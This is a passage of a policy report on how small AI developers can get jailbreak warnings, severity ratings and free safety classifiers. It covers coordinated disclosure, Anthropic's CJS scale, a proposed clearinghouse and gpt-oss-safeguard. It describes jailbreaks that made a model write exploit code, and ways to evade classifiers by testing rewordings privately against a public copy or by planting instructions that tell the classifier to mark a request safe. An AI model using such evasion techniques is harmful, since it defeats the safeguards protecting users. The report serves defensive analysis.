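News of a second industry body emerged in September 2026. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027. They first wanted a body under federal oversight, but the draft executive order for one did not win enough support inside the administration. They are modelling it on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Standards Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies have not decided how it would enforce its rules.

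The reported plans contain no tools, warnings or money for small developers. If the Authority publishes its testing standards, a small company could follow them without designing its own. But customers might also start demanding a certified audit, which a large company could pay for much more easily. FINRA's example suggests that a self-regulator could reduce this disadvantage by basing its fees on a firm's size, as FS-ISAC does with its dues.

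On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's xAI) signed a voluntary accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

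These steps concern each company's own conduct and do not help small developers. The accord may still matter for the Forum, because Nvidia and SpaceX, which are not members, have now made safety promises alongside four companies that are. Both are natural candidates for the Forum's pilot with other frontier companies.

### How companies kept an earlier promise to share

The 2026 accord follows a set of voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 and 2024, which included a promise to share information. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked how well 16 companies had kept those commitments. The researchers split the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, four of which cover information sharing, and gave a company a point only if it had itself published evidence by the end of 2024. Two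 of the researchers scored each item separately and agreed on about three quarters of them, and the group then settled the rest.

| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Joining or setting up a forum for sharing | 16 of 16 |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belonging to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| Sharing information with governments | 2 of 16 |

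All 16 companies met the easiest indicator because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Wang and colleagues found no clear sign that members used the consortium to share information about risks. Seven companies met the harder test, most of them through the Frontier Model Forum.

Across all 30 indicators, the Forum's six members averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%. The Forum admits only firms with ample resources and a record of safety work, so this gap does not show that membership made them more responsible. The scores also predate the March 2025 agreement, and companies would have received no credit for information they shared in secret.

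Wang and colleagues recommend that companies that make such promises publish a report six months later on what they did about each one. The Forum could do the same for its pilot, without revealing any prompts, by stating how many warnings it had sent to developers outside its membership, how many of those developers were small, and how many had fixed the flaw.

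## Reporting jailbreaks to every developer they affect

Outside researchers find many jailbreaks. They aren't bound by the Forum's rules, so they could warn a start-up as easily as a frontier developer. Software security has a routine for such warnings called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells every affected company, gives them a limited time to fix the flaw, and then publishes it. AI developers have not yet agreed on a version of this routine.

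### Why one finding concerns many developers

A universal jailbreak, which gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful requests, may also work on other companies' models. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, write that flaws often transfer, so someone who finds one might ideally warn a dozen or more organisations.

When a small developer fine-tunes a published model, the new model usually inherits the original's flaws, and so do products built on it. Models that companies train separately also have much in common, because developers use overlapping public text and similar methods to teach refusals. But a jailbreak that works on one model is never certain to work on another. One company's classifier may catch a prompt that gets through at another company, so somebody has to try the jailbreak on each model.

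Even the best-guarded models sometimes fail. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, put the chance that a single attempt would break the safeguards against helping with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. Developers will therefore need a way to receive jailbreak reports for as long as they run models.

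At present, a report usually reaches only the first company it is sent to. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used incompatible categories. Eight of the 12 systems involved some coordination with other organisations, but the paper found little evidence that AI developers passed reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Forum members may share some reports in confidence, which a survey of this kind would miss. Other developers hear of the flaw only if the finder tells them, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in a dozen forms could take a day or more.

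### Missing channels and restrictive agreements

Some developers have no suitable form for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that in August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete route for reporting them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper has found serious jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments.

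Google thinks jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines and are a poor fit for a disclosure programme, so it relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but had no way to describe a method of attack or learn whether anyone had acted. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. SpaceX's AI division provides an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Developers may stay silent partly because they fear that a recorded flaw will later be used in court.

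OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons through bug bounty programmes. Researchers must apply, and those accepted must sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent", and OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A researcher who has signed with one company and then finds that their jailbreak also works on a rival's model cannot tell whether warning the rival would break the contract, and this uncertainty does more harm when the jailbreak affects more models.

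The companies also judge the severity of each report themselves, mostly by unpublished criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this tempts companies to play findings down, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave's organisation has good contacts at the leading companies but still finds that they dispute severity, set their own timetables for repairs and do not promise to act. These accounts come from people who report flaws, and the companies might dispute some of them, but the contract terms are documented.

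Anthropic has a second programme with looser terms. It covers jailbreaks that unlock dangerous hacking abilities in Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026.

| | Hacking (Fable 5) | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Anyone | Researchers whom Anthropic accepts |
| Confidentiality agreement | No | Yes, including flaws already fixed |
| Payment | No | Yes |
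| Telling other affected developers | Expressly allowed | No clear permission |
| Publishing | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's consent |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the hacking programme just after a jailbreak had led the US government to restrict Fable 5. More secrecy about weapons is also reasonable, because software companies can patch a vulnerability that a jailbroken model reveals, but there is no comparable fix for people's vulnerability to a new pathogen. This justifies keeping prompts and answers private, but not stopping a researcher from privately warning another developer whose model gives the same answers.

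### A common scale for severity

Researchers at Amazon reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government then imposed export controls on the model on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended the model for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act.

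In July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a standard it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only hacking and scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have | Existing tools do as much | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
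| Breadth | How many hacking tasks the same technique unlocks | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

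A grader scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise the grader adds the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safe behaviour across many hacking tasks rates CJS-4, and getting a model to repeat an attack from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

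Graders can raise the calculated level if they think the sum understates the danger, for example because the developer has no quick fix, the jailbreak combines with another open flaw, or it has already produced one exceptionally dangerous result. They cannot lower it, so a developer cannot use its own judgement to reduce the calculated level. The developer can still influence the rating through the scores, which also involve judgement.

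Because the CJS score accounts for discoverability, a jailbreak scores lower if the researcher keeps it secret than if they post it on social media. That makes sense as a measure of urgency, but a bounty that paid by CJS level would reward careless disclosure.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. Oracle, some of whose products were affected, said the flaw was easy to exploit over a network without a password and scored it 10.0 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for rating software flaws.

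Suppose somebody had used a jailbreak in December 2021 to make a model find Log4Shell before the public knew of it. If no other tool could have found it, the attacker would have gained access to a huge number of systems, and the jailbreak would rate as severe. If somebody used the same jailbreak today to find the flaw in an old copy of the software, it would rate CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero. The rating drops even though the flaw is as bad as ever for a system that still has it, because CVSS measures the severity of the flaw, whereas CJS measures what an attacker gains from the jailbreak.

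In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own version of the scale. Ferreira reported that it resembles CVSS and that its criteria include capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond to three of the axes in the July draft. The clearest change is that the scale now has the backing of the Forum, whose members include OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic had not named either company among its drafting partners.

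The wider backing does not make the scale independent. In Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, written about the early draft, a security practitioner warned that a scale run by the companies it rates would have the same credibility problem as software vendors that score their own flaws. The author would prefer an open security body such as OWASP to run it, but is a founding member of OWASP's competing project. The article's second objection, which matters more to small developers, is that the danger of a jailbreak depends on what the model can reach. A chatbot that answers customers' questions is a very different target from an agent that controls a company's servers. Small companies would have to adjust the ratings for this themselves, and the author expects most organisations not to bother, as happened with CVSS.

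### How an open-weight model can lower a rating

When Anthropic rates a jailbreak, it measures how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, which include weaker AI models. A capable open-weight model with poor safeguards can therefore lower the rating of a jailbreak in another developer's model.

When Anthropic repeated the work from the Amazon report with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could also write the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. It had an interest in that conclusion because it was trying to get Fable 5 back on sale, but it named the models it had tested, so others can repeat the comparison.

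In the first section's example, Model A has a capability of 100 behind strong safeguards and Model B has 70 behind weak ones. A jailbreak that makes A perform tasks needing a capability of 65 gives attackers nothing they could not get from B, so it rates CJS-0. A jailbreak that unlocks tasks needing 80 gives them something new. If B's builder then releases a version with a capability of 90, this second jailbreak no longer provides a capability gain, and its rating falls to CJS-0. Yet nobody has repaired A, and attackers can now use either model for those tasks.

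The lower rating correctly measures what the jailbreak adds, but it is misleading if people read it as a measure of how safe they are, or if the developer of A treats it as a reason to leave the flaw alone. In June, Anthropic still responded by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although the classifier also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

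Graders could avoid the problem by publishing two levels, one measured against every available tool and one measured against every tool except other AI models. A large gap between the two would show that another model already offers the dangerous ability, and that model's builder most needs a warning. The draft also leaves open whether the comparison should include open-weight models whose users have removed the safeguards. It should, because attackers can use them too.

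The initial score also leaves out how many developers a jailbreak affects, because breadth counts hacking tasks, not models. A jailbreak that works on 20 companies' models gets the same initial score as one that works only on Fable 5. Graders may raise the level when a jailbreak affects many developers, but they aren't required to test it on other companies' models.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

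Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would do this work. It would handle a report in four stages:

- **Intake.** A researcher reports the jailbreak at any time of year, after an identity check and under an agreement that restricts only the hazardous details.
- **Grading.** Staff rate it on a scale common to all developers, and outside specialists check whether the model's answers are really dangerous.
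- **Notice and repair.** The clearinghouse tells all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same moment. An embargo, or period of agreed silence, gives the developers time to fix their models, and the clearinghouse helps them share fixes.
- **Publication.** When the embargo ends, the researcher can describe the work publicly, with credit and a bounty. The clearinghouse publishes how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the repairs took.

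The model for reporting jailbreaks to every affected developer is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has received reports of software flaws since 1988. It contacts the affected vendors, arranges an embargo and publishes an advisory once fixes are out. No vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely, because the centre and the finder both know about it.

FLARE-AI, an open-source website that Longpre and colleagues released in July 2026, could feed reports into such a body. Anyone can use it to describe a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. Six questions are compulsory, and a detailed report can cover about 30. The site produces a standard machine-readable file, suggests recipients, and is designed to send the file simultaneously to all the recipients the finder chooses. It keeps no copy. At launch it was still a demonstration that delivered reports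 to only a few organisations.

CERT/CC is one of the bodies connected to FLARE-AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, its specialists review each report from FLARE-AI and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that have built the model into their own products. This last group matters here because it includes many small developers.

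Neither the tool nor the proposal yet ensures that small developers hear about a flaw. FLARE-AI chooses recipients based on the models the finder lists, and most finders will have tested only the best-known ones. A clearinghouse would have to run the jailbreak on other models itself. Fifty test requests on 200 widely used models would produce 10,000 answers, which software could sort so that specialists read only those that look dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write mainly about frontier developers. They want these developers to help design the grading scale and to pay the bounties, but they do not say who would pay the staff.

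Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that standard, machine-readable reports may favour large organisations with the engineers to process them. The developers they consulted were Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, so a ten-person company had little influence on the design. A plain-language email to a named person would probably help such a company more than a data file.

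### What a small developer should receive

The clearinghouse would also have to decide how much to tell each developer.

| What the developer receives | What it can do with it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompts | Reproduce the attack, repair the model and confirm the repair | Anyone who obtains the prompts can use them |
| Training data derived from the prompts | Teach its model or classifier to refuse similar requests | Careful attackers may work back to the technique, and the developer cannot fully test the result |
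| A warning that its model is vulnerable | Limit risky features, delay a release or ask for help | It cannot repair the flaw on its own |

Full prompts are most useful to a company with a red team, but the risk of a leak grows with every recipient, as the Forum's case showed. A ten-person company may not have anyone who can use a prompt to fix its model, so it would take on the risk for little benefit. The clearinghouse should send full prompts only to developers that have passed an identity and security check, run a model on which the jailbreak works, and have someone who can fix the problem. A small company that meets those conditions should get the prompts on the same day as OpenAI.

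A large file of derived data may reveal how an attack works, because examples that teach a model to recognise the attack have to resemble it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the clearinghouse host shared datasets securely. A small developer could then send its model or classifier to the clearinghouse, which would train it on the data and return it without giving the developer the data. The clearinghouse could also run the original prompts against the repaired model and report only the share that still got through. That would overcome the second drawback in the table but require more staff and computing power. Somebody would also need to check that the repaired model still answers harmless questions, since Anthropic's own repair made Fable 5 refuse more of them.

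A bare warning takes almost no effort to send and reveals little, so every affected developer should receive one. It should include the model's name, the kind of harm, its severity, and where to get help. A hospital software company could respond by switching off a feature for a week. A warning alone would disappoint a developer that wants to repair its model, but it is far better than nothing, which is what most small developers get now.

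### Why an embargo fails for downloaded weights

An embargo is meant to give developers time to repair vulnerable copies of a model before attackers learn of the flaw. A company that runs its model on its own servers can install a new classifier there, and every user then gets the repaired system. An open-weight builder can publish a corrected model, but it cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded. The jailbreak will still work on those copies when the details become public, however long the embargo lasts.

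Some users of ordinary software also neglect to install updates, but they have a reason to install them because they are the likely victims of an attack. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it is the attacker, and will deliberately keep the vulnerable version or train the refusals away.

Jailbreaks in open-weight models matter most where honest companies run those models for the public, because users of a start-up's chatbot can type prompts but cannot alter the weights. The start-up can install a corrected version or put a classifier in front of the model. An embargo can protect these services if the clearinghouse finds the companies that run them and gives them time to act. A model tuned from the old weights does not receive the correction automatically, so its developer would have to repeat the tuning on the new version or repair its own model.

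If a jailbreak still works on downloaded copies, the public report should describe the type of flaw, its severity and the repair, but the working prompt should stay restricted even after the embargo ends. Sites that distribute models could help spread the warning. For example, Hugging Face, which contributed to FLARE-AI, could put a notice on the page of an affected model and on the pages of models that list it as their base.

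## Free safety classifiers: gpt-oss-safeguard and ROOST

A developer that learns of a new jailbreak can respond quickly if it already runs a safety classifier. Free ones have existed since Meta released Llama Guard in 2023. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight classifier that applies whatever rules the developer writes. OpenAI worked on the release with Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a nonprofit that distributes free safety software.

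A classifier protects a hosted service but not downloaded weights, because anyone who runs the model themselves can leave the classifier out. A builder that only publishes weights can still use a classifier to screen its training data, as Mistral does, but any protection for users' copies has to be in the weights.

### How gpt-oss-safeguard reaches a verdict

To build a conventional classifier, a company labels thousands of examples as safe or unsafe and trains a model on them. The model is never given the written policy and has to infer it from the differences between the two groups. It runs quickly and needs little compute, but the company has to retrain it whenever the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an alternative in which the developer supplies the policy along with each piece of content, and the model reasons through the policy in writing before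 it gives a verdict.

Suppose a start-up runs a homework helper for teenagers. Its policy forbids advice on extreme dieting but allows questions about nutrition. A pupil asks how few calories a person can eat and still do well in PE. The model might label the question a violation, explaining that it mentions sport but asks for a minimum intake, which the policy forbids. If the start-up finds this too strict, it can add a sentence to the policy, and the change applies from the next request. OpenAI lets developers decide what to do with a verdict, which affects who is responsible when one is wrong.

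OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The public version comes in two sizes and handles only text. The larger has 117 billion parameters, and OpenAI says it fits on a single H100, an expensive data-centre processor. The smaller has 21 billion and, according to TechInformed, fits on a graphics processor (GPU) with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, alter and sell both.

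### Accuracy and OpenAI's caveats

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with Safety Reasoner, GPT-5 and the general-purpose model that OpenAI adapted to make the larger of the two.

| Model | Right on every policy at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation test (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
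| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (the starting point) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column look low because the model receives several policies together and gets credit only if it is right about all of them. With five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%. F1 combines the share of harmful content that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. ToxicChat consists of real users' messages to a chatbot.

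The free models score close to OpenAI's internal tool on the two simpler tests but six to nine points below it on the hardest. The extra training raised the larger model's score on the hardest test by almost 14 points.

OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. Reasoning also takes time and computing power, so OpenAI does not run Safety Reasoner on everything. It first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content worth examining, and it does some of the reasoning after the user already has an answer. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

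### Newer open classifiers

Many of the classifiers that other companies have released since then save computation by not reasoning before they answer. Mistral's Shieldstral, released in August 2026, has 3 billion parameters and handles images as well as text. The developer phrases the policy as a question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the model returns only the probability that the answer is yes. Mistral taught it to tell similar policies apart by having a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one policy but not a similar one (*Introducing Shieldstral*, 2026).

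Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* gives F1 scores for six open classifiers, including these:

| Classifier | Parameters | ToxicChat | OpenAI's 2022 test | Chatbot answers (WildGuardTest) | Prompts in many languages (RTP-LX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral (Mistral) | 3 billion | 84.1% | 81.4% | 80.4% | 70.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | 21 billion | 79.8% | 84.0% | 80.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 8 billion | 75.6% | 74.7% | 79.6% | 67.3% |
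| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (Nvidia) | 4 billion | 72.2% | 74.7% | 77.6% | 86.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 12 billion | 51.0% | 73.9% | 66.8% | 43.9% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 9 billion | 62.4% | 78.6% | 34.5% | 36.7% |

Mistral's scores for OpenAI's model are close to OpenAI's own, which makes the comparison somewhat more credible. No classifier is best on every test. The older ones are also at a disadvantage because each uses its own list of harms, which may differ from the tests' definitions. For this reason, *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) does not rank its own classifier against several open ones.

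A high score doesn't prove that a classifier follows the developer's policy. Ponak points out in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that the classifier's built-in judgement may happen to match the test's rules, in which case it will fail a developer whose rules differ. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports F1 scores of 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, 91.8% for Nvidia's model and 91.3% for Shieldstral on policies absent from Shieldstral's training. The top two models reason before answering, so reasoning seems to give a small advantage on unfamiliar rules.

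*Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community*, published by the company Zentropi in November 2026, scores models on how faithfully they follow a supplied policy. It reports 0.777 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 0.766 for Zentropi's own new and much less expensive classifier, CoPE-B-S1, and 0.045 for Llama Guard 4. Because Zentropi was promoting CoPE-B-S1, a small lead on its test would mean little, but the lead over Llama Guard 4 is very large. One of the newer models is a better choice for a small developer with unusual rules.

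### ROOST and the software around a classifier

A developer who uses a classifier also needs software that acts on its flags and a place where people can review them. ROOST tries to supply both. Its origins go back to 2018, when Twitter bought Smyte, a company that checked content for other platforms. According to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* (2025), Twitter cut off Smyte's customers 30 minutes after announcing the purchase. One of them was the chat platform Discord, which had to build its own system and later helped found ROOST.

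Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox founded ROOST in February 2025 with several philanthropic funders, including the Knight Foundation and Eric Schmidt's organisations. François's *Launching ROOST* puts the initial funding at $28 million, little more than half the annual income of FS-ISAC, the banks' information-sharing centre. ROOST doesn't charge dues or write content rules.

ROOST offers two main programs, Osprey and Coop. Osprey, which Discord donated, applies a platform's rules to events as they happen, for example by blocking an account that sends 500 identical messages. Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use it. Coop is a console in which moderators review flagged material and report child abuse images to the American authorities. ROOST used donors' money to buy Coop's technology from a start-up called Cove. Both programs were designed mainly for platforms where users post content, but an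 AI company could send material flagged by a classifier to Coop for review.

ROOST also runs a "model community", where developers and users of open classifiers exchange test results, advice and written policies. Besides gpt-oss-safeguard, the community includes Shieldstral, Zentropi's models and a suicide-prevention classifier from the Canadian institute Mila. Mila (2026) reports that it had found little open software for harms specific to chatbots.

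Policies may be the more valuable part of this exchange, because a classifier that follows any rules is only as good as the rules it gets. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of teen-safety policies through the community, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. They cover six areas:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
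- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

The homework start-up could use the third policy instead of writing its own rule on dieting. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) explains that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. It calls the policies a starting point and says they do not reflect all of OpenAI's internal policies or safeguards.

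### The arithmetic of a million requests

Suppose a small developer receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That produces 95 correct flags and 9,999 false alarms, so more than 99% of the flags are wrong.

The developer can pass the flagged requests to a second, more careful classifier that keeps 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones. About 86 correct flags and 200 false ones remain.

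| | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Review at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 168 hours a day |
| Both stages | 86 | 200 | 30% | Under 5 hours a day |

The developer would need 21 people on eight-hour shifts to review every flag from the first stage alone. Adding the second stage would reduce the work to an afternoon for one person, but would miss about nine more harmful requests. The developer could instead refuse flagged requests automatically and have a person review cases only before closing an account. It would then refuse one harmless request in 100 with the first stage alone, or one in 5,000 with both.

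These results depend on the two classifiers making independent errors. If both mistake crime fiction for real plans, the second might still flag 20% of the false alarms instead of 2%. About 2,000 would remain, and reviewing them would take more than four people.

Computing costs less than staff if a cheaper model screens the requests first. AI Viewer's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* listed a hosted price of 7.5 cents per million input tokens in April 2026. If each check takes in 1,000 tokens, most of them the policy, and the model writes 300 more at four times the input price, checking every request with gpt-oss-safeguard costs about $165 a day. A first stage at Zentropi's regular price of one cent per million tokens costs $10, and using gpt-oss-safeguard only on the flagged requests adds less than $2. At $30 an hour, the reviewer costs about $143 a day, or 12 times as much as the computing for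 both stages.

Real error rates can be far worse. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of Meta's classifier, on a curated set of violations. The classifier caught 85% of them and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless items. At those rates, the example would produce 85 correct flags and about 90,000 false alarms, about 1,800 of which would survive the second stage. Ordinary traffic may be easier to judge than test items, so the real number of false alarms could be lower. The same classifier caught only 54% of attempts to hijack an AI agent through hidden instructions, a kind of attack its categories were not designed to cover.

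This problem is hard to see in benchmark scores because the tests contain a far higher share of harmful material than real traffic does. The example's first stage would have an F1 of 97% on a test that is half harmful, but about 2% on the developer's own traffic. A developer therefore has to measure false alarms on a sample of its own requests before relying on a classifier.

Suppliers rarely publish figures from real use. When OpenAI released a classifier for child abuse images in November 2026, it published an evaluation from live use. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed this as a first in a field where platforms depend on a handful of opaque classifiers, in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Two of the paper's authors, Camille François and Juliet Shen, have led work at ROOST, which has an interest in openness. However, the false-alarm arithmetic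 supports their point.

### What OpenAI keeps back

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard without any additional biological or cybersecurity data. For its own defences against biological misuse, OpenAI uses specialised classifiers to find relevant conversations, then uses Safety Reasoner to compare the answers with a detailed list of risk categories. A small developer can write a biology policy for the free model, but needs a biologist to write it well. Biology is also a complex risk, and OpenAI recommends considering a dedicated classifier for such risks.

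The examples that OpenAI labels to train and test its safety systems are also private. Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* observes that the tools are now open while the policies and examples behind OpenAI's own systems are not. A small developer would have to collect tens of thousands of examples itself to follow OpenAI's advice and train a dedicated classifier.

There are good safety reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed policy on pathogens can reveal the difficult steps in working with them, and a labelled set of attacks contains working jailbreaks. Leaving the data out also simplified the release, because OpenAI had added nothing on biology or hacking and so concluded that its earlier study of worst-case misuse of the gpt-oss models still applied. These reasons are much weaker for policies on harassment or self-harm, where a detailed rule gives an attacker little,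 so OpenAI could share more of those without much risk.

For the hazardous subjects, a frontier developer could run its classifier as a service for vetted small companies. The companies would send it requests and receive verdicts without holding the classifier or its training data. But they would have to send their users' conversations to a competitor, so an independent host would be better.

### Practising on a public classifier

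Publishing a classifier lets attackers test requests against it in private. An attacker who keeps rewording a harmful request will probably get a version through eventually, but on a hosted service the failed attempts would produce flags, and the company could close the account. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can test each version privately and send only the one that passed. If the classifier reports a probability, the search is even easier because the attacker can see whether each change helps.

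This is especially damaging to a two-stage system, because a request that passes the first stage never reaches the second. A public first stage can therefore let attackers avoid a private second one. The developer can reduce the risk by sending a random 1% of unflagged requests to the second stage. This would reveal a widely used trick, but the roughly 10,000 extra checks could produce up to 200 more false alarms a day and add about 70% to the reviewer's work.

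An attacker can also write instructions to the classifier, such as a line telling it to mark the request as safe. OpenAI tested a similar trick, in which a user tries to make the model say a forbidden phrase. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, and both did worse than the general-purpose models they came from. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, so the rates may differ when they act as classifiers, but these results are low enough to justify testing the models before use.

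Defenders of openness compare classifiers with open-source security software, such as the OpenSSL encryption library. Attackers can read the code of such software, but so can the many people who find and repair its flaws. The comparison holds only in part, because a programmer can fix a faulty line of code for good, whereas a classifier will always misjudge some wordings, and retraining it changes which ones.

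A developer that writes its own policy gets some protection, because attackers who don't know the rules can't practice against an exact copy. That protection disappears if hundreds of small companies install the same shared policies unchanged. Each company should at least adapt the wording, set its own blocking threshold and watch for accounts that are flagged repeatedly.

Publishing a safety classifier is still worthwhile for most kinds of harm. Without a free classifier, many small developers would have none, and casual misusers would have no filter to evade. Outsiders can measure an open classifier's errors, and no supplier can switch it off as Twitter did with Smyte. The argument for keeping a classifier private is stronger for biological weapons, because a single determined attacker who practised evading a public one could do enormous harm.

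### Languages with weak coverage

Shieldstral supports 12 languages, but not Hindi, Bengali, Swahili or Zulu. Attackers can exploit such gaps by translating their requests, and people who make harmless requests in those languages may be wrongly refused more often.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on general-knowledge questions in 14 languages. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85% correctly in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. The smaller model, which a small company can run most easily, scored 53% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that this test does not directly measure classification, but a model that misunderstands a question is unlikely to classify it well.

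*Open Collaboration in Action* (Chang, Jernite and Shen) reports that at a workshop held by ROOST, Hugging Face and OpenAI in December 2025, some of the 75 participants tested policies for humanitarian aid written in languages other than English. A company in Lagos could run a similar test with a few hundred Yoruba requests that its own staff have labelled. It has language skills that OpenAI may lack, and sharing the results could help other developers.

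### Who maintains a donated tool

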